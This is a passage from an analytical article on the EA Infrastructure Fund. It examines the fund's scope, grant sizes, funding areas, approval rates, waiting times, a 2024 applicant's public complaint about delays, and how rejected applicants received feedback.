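Some donors found EAIF's scope unclear in 2021 and questioned, for example, whether a $100,000 grant for work on Britain's resilience to catastrophic risks belonged in the LTFF. Hutchinson accepted that the fund's remit was not yet clearly defined. The principles-first strategy was partly an answer to this, but a commenter on the plan pointed out that it would leave new organisations raising money for global health with nowhere obvious to apply, since EA Funds' global health fund was not accepting applications. Linchuan Zhang agreed that this was probably the most important short-term problem. He doubted that donors to the global health fund wanted to pay for such projects, or that EA Funds could easily find people to evaluate them.

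Critics also worried that the managers leaned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a major moral priority. EA Funds replied in 2021 that it had received far more strong applications for fund manager positions from longtermists, and that it was trying to recruit people with other views. The May 2021 report promised to balance worldviews according to how plausible the committee found them, which is a weak safeguard if most of the committee shares one worldview.

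A manager's worldview could clearly affect an application's chances, but EAIF funded some projects that some of its managers thought nearly useless. In the June 2021 session, one manager called EAIF's work on effective giving an almost complete waste of money from a longtermist perspective, and probably from others. The fund had just granted $144,072 for a book and research on the psychology of effective giving, which Hutchinson supported. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues still listed the risk of one narrow worldview dominating the fund as an open question.

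A former member of the movement made a broader criticism in a comment on Harris's 2024 post. He argued that when a few funders have wide discretion and unpredictable standards, people whose careers depend on the next grant have a strong incentive to repeat popular views. He said training people to think independently would not remove that incentive. Harris agreed that his suggested epistemics projects would not help much and asked whether more varied sources of funding would. The critic thought they would help, but perhaps not enough.

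### Checking the results of past grants

Hits-based giving depends on managers' estimates of small chances of large success, so it needs some check on whether those successes happen. EAIF still had no formal process for this in January 2024, when Barnes said the fund did not systematically classify grants as successes or failures. It collected short reports from grantees, but Michael Aird wrote in about 2021 that the fund did not make heavy use of them to improve its decisions.

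Aird blamed the lack of proper evaluation on a severe shortage of people who could do the work. Barnes's explanation was that EAIF's grants took longer to have an effect than those of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and had weaker evidence behind them. He believed the average EAIF grant did more good than a typical GiveWell grant, but acknowledged that this rested on many assumptions people could reasonably dispute. He also considered the lack of evaluation a problem and wanted to fix it.

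The difficulty is real for a small number of grants. In the invented example above, ten risky grants would all fail 35% of the time if the chance of success was 10%, and 60% of the time if it was 5%, so ten failures would not show which estimate was right. But EAIF made 499 grants between the start of 2020 and December 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. Across that many, a 10% success rate would produce about 50 successes and a 5% rate about 25, a noticeable difference. Even a rough review of old grants could therefore have tested whether the strategy was working.

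Donors cannot rely on an outside review of EAIF. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate effectively, has examined EA Funds' grantmaking on animal welfare and catastrophic risks but not EAIF's, so it does not recommend the fund. In its 2026 job description, CEA asked the new Head of EAIF to explain grant decisions publicly, but did not list evaluating past grants among the responsibilities.

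## What grant records and applicants' accounts show

### How large the grants are

According to Besceli, EAIF made 40 grants totaling $1.4 million in 2024, an average of about $35,000. In 2025 it had made 34 grants totaling $2.4 million by late November, an average of about $71,000, and expected to reach $2.8 million by the end of the year.

A few large grants can raise an average a lot, so the doubling of the average grant doesn't mean a typical applicant could expect twice as much. EAIF recently gave $393,510 to an organisation whose former participants publish AI alignment research. Giving What We Can's page on the EA Funds programme also lists $280,265 for Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very wealthy donors. If both grants belong to the 2025 total, they make up 28% of it, and the other 32 grants average about $54,000.

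Besceli doesn't give a median, which would be a better guide to the typical grant, but EA Funds published every amount from the spring 2021 round. Those 26 grants ranged from $1,787 for a German-language podcast to $248,300 for Rethink Priorities. The median was $30,000 and the mean about $47,000, and the three largest grants made up 40% of the total. Among 31 EAIF grants from 2023 in EA Funds' public data, the median was $15,500 and the mean about $22,000.

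Local groups usually receive much less. For September to December 2021, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues listed 34 grants for organising groups, half of all the fund's grants. The median was about $8,400, and the smallest, $750 to Chicago Rationality, was below the $1,000 minimum that EA Funds had published that June. In the same months, EAIF gave $300,000 to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities.

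An applicant can learn more from grants for similar work than from any average. The examples below come from Besceli and two payout reports, *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) and *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| Grant | Recipient | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,050 | Richard Chappell, a philosopher | Release from teaching one university course | Zhang and colleagues |
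| $9,218 | Effective Altruism Sweden | A three-day conference for 100 people | Zhang and colleagues |
| $13,200 | An early-career professional | Six months to choose between three career paths | Barnes and Zhang |
| $23,000 | EA Netherlands | About 40% of the cost of an Amsterdam office for a year | Zhang and colleagues |
| $93,000 | Effective Altruism Australia | Pay for its first salaried chief executive | Besceli |
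| $114,411 | Training for Good | An eight-month programme in European technology policy, mostly stipends for eight graduates | Barnes and Zhang |
| $168,000 | Rethink Priorities | Improvements to a model that compares causes | Zhang and colleagues |

EAIF can grant much more or much less than an applicant requests. A student group in Birmingham asked for $5,025 to run a careers event and received $10,000. Rethink Priorities asked for $29,600 to survey the movement and received $15,000, because EAIF's managers thought that organisations with their own questions for the survey should pay the rest.

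### Totals that are easy to misread

EA Funds' page for EAIF lists a payout of $1,386,854 under the second quarter of 2024. Zhang and colleagues reported the same payout for 16 June 2023 to 31 March 2024. The amount is almost the same as EAIF's total for calendar year 2024, but the two periods overlap by only three months.

The same list leaves out most of the grants from 2022, EAIF's largest year. It includes the $2,079,927 that the fund recommended in the first five months of 2023 but not the $11.3 million it recommended in 2022, although Barnes and Zhang reported both amounts together. The list therefore makes EAIF's growth look far steadier than it was, since the fund's 2024 total was about an eighth of its 2022 total.

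There are no published grant figures for 2026. In spring 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025. Besceli had planned to publish a new payout report within a few months of November 2025, but the latest one on the fund's page still covers the period ending in March 2024.

### Which projects receive the money

More than half of the money in 2024 went to local groups and to services for the movement, such as shared offices and support programmes. The table compares Besceli's figures for that year with Zhang and colleagues' figures for an earlier, overlapping period.

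| Project area | 2024 | Share of 2024 total | June 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services and infrastructure | $414,210 | 29% | $179,957 (6 grants) |
| Effective altruism groups | $375,700 | 26% | $456,780 (18 grants) |
| Research | $249,811 | 18% | $216,535 (6 grants) |
| Content, such as podcasts and videos | $154,800 | 11% | $78,216 (3 grants) |
| Effective giving | $134,488 | 9% | $53,000 (2 grants) |
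| Community building for particular causes or careers | $86,574 | 6% | $312,304 (6 grants) |
| Individual funding | $9,000 | 1% | None listed |

The two reports define some areas slightly differently, and the amounts in the right-hand column add up to about $90,000 less than the reported total. Even so, funding for cause-specific groups fell substantially, as one would expect from the principles-first strategy. But the earlier figure comes from only six grants, so two or three large ones could account for much of the difference.

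The 1% for individual funding mainly covers career exploration and building skills. People applying on their own can also receive money under other headings. In late 2024, for example, EAIF gave Alfredo Parra $59,000 for research and community building aimed at reducing extreme pain, more than six times the year's total for individual funding. The small share is more discouraging for people who want a few months' pay to change careers.

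Besceli said the split in 2025 was similar to the one in 2024.

### Approval rates

In spring 2021 EAIF received 79 applications, desk-rejected 21 and funded 25 of the remaining 58, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more*, but EAIF's payout report for the round lists 26 grants. The table gives the later figures EAIF has published.

| Period | Applications | Desk rejections | Approved | Approval rate without desk rejections | Approval rate for all applications |
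|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 79 | 21 | 25 | 43% | 32% |
| May to August 2021 | – | – | 42 | 71% | – |
| September to December 2021 | – | – | 68 | 78.5% | – |
| 2022 | 595 | 77 | 264 | 51% | 44% |
| January to 5 June 2023 | 280, of which 34 undecided | 52 | 83 | 43% | 34% of those decided |
| 16 June 2023 to March 2024 | 266 | 93 | 49 | 28% | 18% |

EAIF's managers thought the 71% rate in mid-2021 looked high. According to the fund, they reviewed their decisions and asked the director of EA Funds to check them quickly, and he found very few grants that seemed too weak. Daniel and colleagues attributed the even higher rate that autumn to an unusually large number of applications from university groups, which were more likely to succeed than other applicants.

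They also put the approval rate for the following four months at just under 71%. The rate for all of 2022 was 51%, so approvals probably became much rarer later that year. The comparison isn't exact, because the mid-2021 rate left out withdrawn applications and the 2022 rate may not have. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the movement, collapsed in November 2022. Barnes and Zhang described grants from 2023 instead of 2022 because the 2023 grants better represented EAIF's funding bar after the collapse.

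The last column of the table is the most useful for new applicants, who cannot know whether a manager will reject their proposal at first reading. Fewer than one in five applications succeeded in the most recent period. That rate may be out of date, and EAIF has not published the number of applications it received after March 2024.

Smaller requests may also have done better. In 2022 applicants asked for about $131,000 on average, and successful ones received about $43,000. In early 2023 the averages were about $61,000 and $25,000. Managers could have refused large requests more often or granted less than applicants asked for, and the averages do not show which.

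### Measured waiting times

From June 2023 to March 2024, EAIF's median response time was 27 days and its average was 42, according to Zhang and colleagues. At least half of applicants therefore waited longer than the three weeks in which EA Funds hoped to answer most people. Some waited much longer, which raised the average.

For grants that EAIF had paid, the median turnaround time was 57 days and the average was 61. Zhang and colleagues did not define turnaround time, but it probably runs from application to payment, since they reported response time separately. The figures also leave out some of the slowest cases. EAIF had approved 49 applications but paid only 41 grants, and at least two of the unpaid grants, including $168,000 for Rethink Priorities, were still waiting for due diligence.

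In March 2024, an EA Funds staff member gave more encouraging figures on response times in an online discussion. The figures combine all of EA Funds' funds, so they do not show how quickly EAIF itself answered.

| Applications submitted in the last | Average time to a decision | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

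A commenter objected that these figures could not include long waits, because anyone who applied in the last 30 days has waited at most 30 days so far.

Suppose ten people apply on the same day. Six get an answer after 15 days and four after 100 days, so the true average wait is (6 × 15 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 49 days. If the fund calculates the average on day 30 and counts the four open applications as 30-day waits, it gets (6 × 15 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 21 days.

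The staff member said that the figures included open applications but did not explain how. If EA Funds counted each open application's age so far as its response time, the 30-day figures are almost useless to an applicant. When applications arrive at a steady rate, those from the last 30 days are about 15 days old on average, so a fund that had answered none of them would report nearly the same figures. The 90-day figures are more informative. By the same method, a fund that had answered nobody would report about 45 days, so EA Funds must have dealt with many applications quickly.

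Responding to the criticism, the staff member said that looking only at open or only at resolved applications changed the results by 0 to 10 days. Selecting applications by decision date had not changed them much either, as far as they could remember. The commenter proposed using only applications at least three months old, and publishing the share still unanswered along with the times for faster and slower cases. The staff member thought this was reasonable but would not commit to keeping such statistics up to date, because of the work involved.

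Another commenter worried that EA Funds counted a withdrawal as the end of the wait, which would shorten the average if people withdrew because the fund was slow. The staff member replied that withdrawals were rare and that slowness caused at most 5% of them. They accepted that a few very slow applications made the general experience much worse, and said that becoming more reliable mattered more than becoming faster.

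No measured waiting times for EAIF have been published since then. In spring 2026 Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long for decisions, particularly where the organisation lacked staff. He was writing about all the funds and gave no numbers.

### The public complaint of 2024

An applicant to EAIF started the discussion of waiting times by posting a complaint on the movement's online forum in March 2024. The applicant had applied on 20 October 2023 for a small grant to provide free therapy to people in the movement, and had given 24 November as a firm deadline. The applicant reported receiving an automatic reply that EAIF expected to decide before then.

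Tom Barnes, the primary investigator, made an initial decision on 20 November and a final recommendation on 30 November, six days after the deadline. He later explained that the managers had recommended something more complicated than the original proposal. On 5 December Caleb Parikh apologised for the delay and told the applicant to expect an update within a few days. On 18 December he wrote that he expected to give a decision that week, but it did not come until 30 January.

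Parikh and the applicant understood the January message differently. Parikh described it as a rejection of the original request, because he did not think EA Funds could show that the project would benefit the public, as charity law requires. He had also said that EAIF was interested in a different version, subject to legal review. The applicant took this as approval, stopped accepting new clients and made promises to other people. In late February Parikh wrote that he still needed legal advice. The applicant published the complaint about two weeks later, after sending 35 emails to three fund managers.

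Parikh apologised for the poor communication and said many of the mistakes were his own, not the wider team's. He disputed that he had made firm promises, saying he had generally described when he aimed to reply, but accepted that he had not made the difference clear. The applicant then quoted the two December emails. Another commenter thought the first was a commitment and the second only a prediction, which seems a fair reading. Parikh also said he had written again on 4 March to explain that the grant was legally difficult, and that he had not known the applicant had stopped taking clients.

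Barnes apologised too, to this applicant and to others who had faced unreasonable delays. He said he should have replied more fully to a request for news in February. He also said that EAIF had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, then three, and by late in the year only himself, working part-time, and Parikh as acting chair. He estimated that the two of them together had done no more than about a quarter of one full-time job for the fund over the previous three months. He expected new managers to ease the workload soon.

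The managers confirmed the main delays, so the complaint is good evidence that EAIF could leave an applicant without a clear answer for months. One case can't show how often this happened, and the legal difficulty made this case unusual.

Several other people in the discussion described similar experiences. One, who applied to EAIF in spring 2023, complained of a very slow decision and poor communication. Another waited almost three months for a decision and meanwhile had to supply information already in the application. A third, who received money after a long delay, did not consider the communication unprofessional and objected mainly to the misleading response times on the form. Some complaints were about the LTFF or did not name a fund. People with bad experiences were also more likely to join the discussion, although one commenter mentioned recent good experiences with EAIF.

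Some commenters thought the applicant should not have changed plans before receiving a firm commitment. One suggested proposing a start date a set number of months after the grant is confirmed, which would suit anyone who has to end other work first.

### Satisfaction scores

The same EA Funds staff member reported high scores from an anonymous feedback form, again for EA Funds as a whole. Out of 5, applicants gave:

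- 4.67 for the application process overall
- 4.58 for the processing time
- 4.3 for the evaluation time
- 4.7 for communication with evaluators

These scores are hard to interpret because the staff member did not know what proportion of applicants had filled in the form. Successful applicants may have been more willing to fill it in, and people still waiting for a decision may not have received it. The scores are also compatible with serious problems for a minority, since 90 scores of 5 and ten scores of 1 still average 4.6. The staff member said that missed emails and misunderstandings caused most of the bad experiences reported on the form.

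### Feedback after a rejection

Rejected applicants have also complained that EA Funds did not tell them why. One volunteer who applied for a small community-building grant received a standard rejection email with no reasons and a request for feedback on the process. The volunteer did not say which fund made the decision. A part-time EA Funds worker expressed sympathy and pointed to notes on why grantmakers do not usually give feedback.

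In EAIF's case, lack of time probably explains much of this. The managers had already shortened their payout reports in 2021 because writing detailed ones left them less time to make grants. Between June 2023 and March 2024, EAIF did not fund 217 applications. Spending half an hour explaining each result would have taken about 109 hours, or roughly eleven weeks of the fund's entire working time at the staffing level Barnes described for that winter.

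Some applicants were dissatisfied with the feedback they received. One applicant in the 2024 discussion said that a manager had described their proposal as unchanged since an earlier rejection, when it was for a completely different project. Another described a call from several years earlier in which the manager raised concerns that the applicant believed the proposal had already addressed. As the applicant remembered it, the manager could no longer defend the rejection by the end of the call, but EAIF did not change its decision. The applicant had not pressed for the money, and warned that some details might be wrong after so long.
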